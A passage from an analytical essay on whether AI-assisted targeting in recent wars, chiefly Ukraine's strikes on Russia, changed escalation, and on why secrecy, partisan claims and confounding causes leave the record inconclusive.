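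Ukraine plans some of its long-range attacks with software such as PRISMA, so Russia has had many chances to react to the use of AI in planning strikes. There is no public sign that it has treated these strikes differently from others.

Russia has reacted to drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes how Ukraine began hitting lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front that spring, partly with the AI-equipped Hornet drone. On 21 May the head of the occupation administration in Kherson restricted civilian lorries on the main road to Crimea. The Russian command also moved elite units south, probably in part because Ukrainian troops were gaining ground there. Any army whose lorries were being hit and whose line was under pressure would take these steps, whether or not AI had guided the drones.

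Russian commanders may not be able to tell which strikes AI planned. A drone may reach a refinery because software found a gap in the air defences or because an earlier strike made one. A Ukrainian research group cited by the institute counted at least 492 strikes on Russian air-defence infrastructure between June 2025 and March 2026. The institute attributes Ukraine's improved position to several factors, including better staff work, the compulsory use of DELTA and Russia's loss of access to Starlink satellite internet.

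A distinct Russian response to AI-planned strikes would look more like Iran's statement of 31 March. A Ukrainian minister has publicly acknowledged that Palantir helps with deep strikes, so Moscow could threaten the company. It could also announce that it would treat AI-planned attacks on certain sites as crossing a red line. Moscow appears to have done neither, but this is only mildly reassuring. Russia was already attacking Ukrainian cities with most of the conventional weapons it could spare, so it had less room to escalate than a state at peace would have.

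### Why the record settles so little

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. The American review of the 1983 scare became public 32 years after the exercise, with some passages blacked out, and historians still argue about it. Equivalent records for 2025 and 2026 include software logs as well as minutes, and armies may delete the logs long before historians ask for them. None of the four governments that used AI in these recent conflicts (the United States, Israel, India and Ukraine) has published a record of what its software recommended before a decision to escalate.

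Public statements by officials and critics are poor evidence of how AI was used. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) warned early in the war that people were blaming AI for mistakes even without evidence that anyone had used it. Iran had an interest in portraying American technology companies as combatants, and American officials wanted to credit AI with their successes. A count of how often people mention AI would mostly reflect these interests.

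Every escalation described here also had a cause unrelated to software that was enough to explain it. India attacked after a massacre, and Iran retaliated after an attack that killed its leader. AI could still have made matters worse, but researchers would need a similar crisis without AI to show that, and they can't arrange one because armies won't stop using their tools for a study.

Accidental outages might show how targeting software affects a war. If Maven had broken down for two days in March 2026, investigators could compare the targets that staff approved on those days with those approved just before and after. A fall in the number of strikes would show that the software had been increasing their pace. A fall in the share of new kinds of target would be more interesting, because it would suggest that the software was also widening the war. The order to remove Claude from government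 systems could allow a similar comparison if staff changed models during the bombing.

Even good records from these wars would not cover the most worrying case, in which a nuclear power at peace receives an AI forecast that its rival is about to attack. India's software located equipment and did not predict an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for years. The closest case is RYAN, which consisted of a list of warning signs and a crude computer model, and many of the people running it did not believe it.
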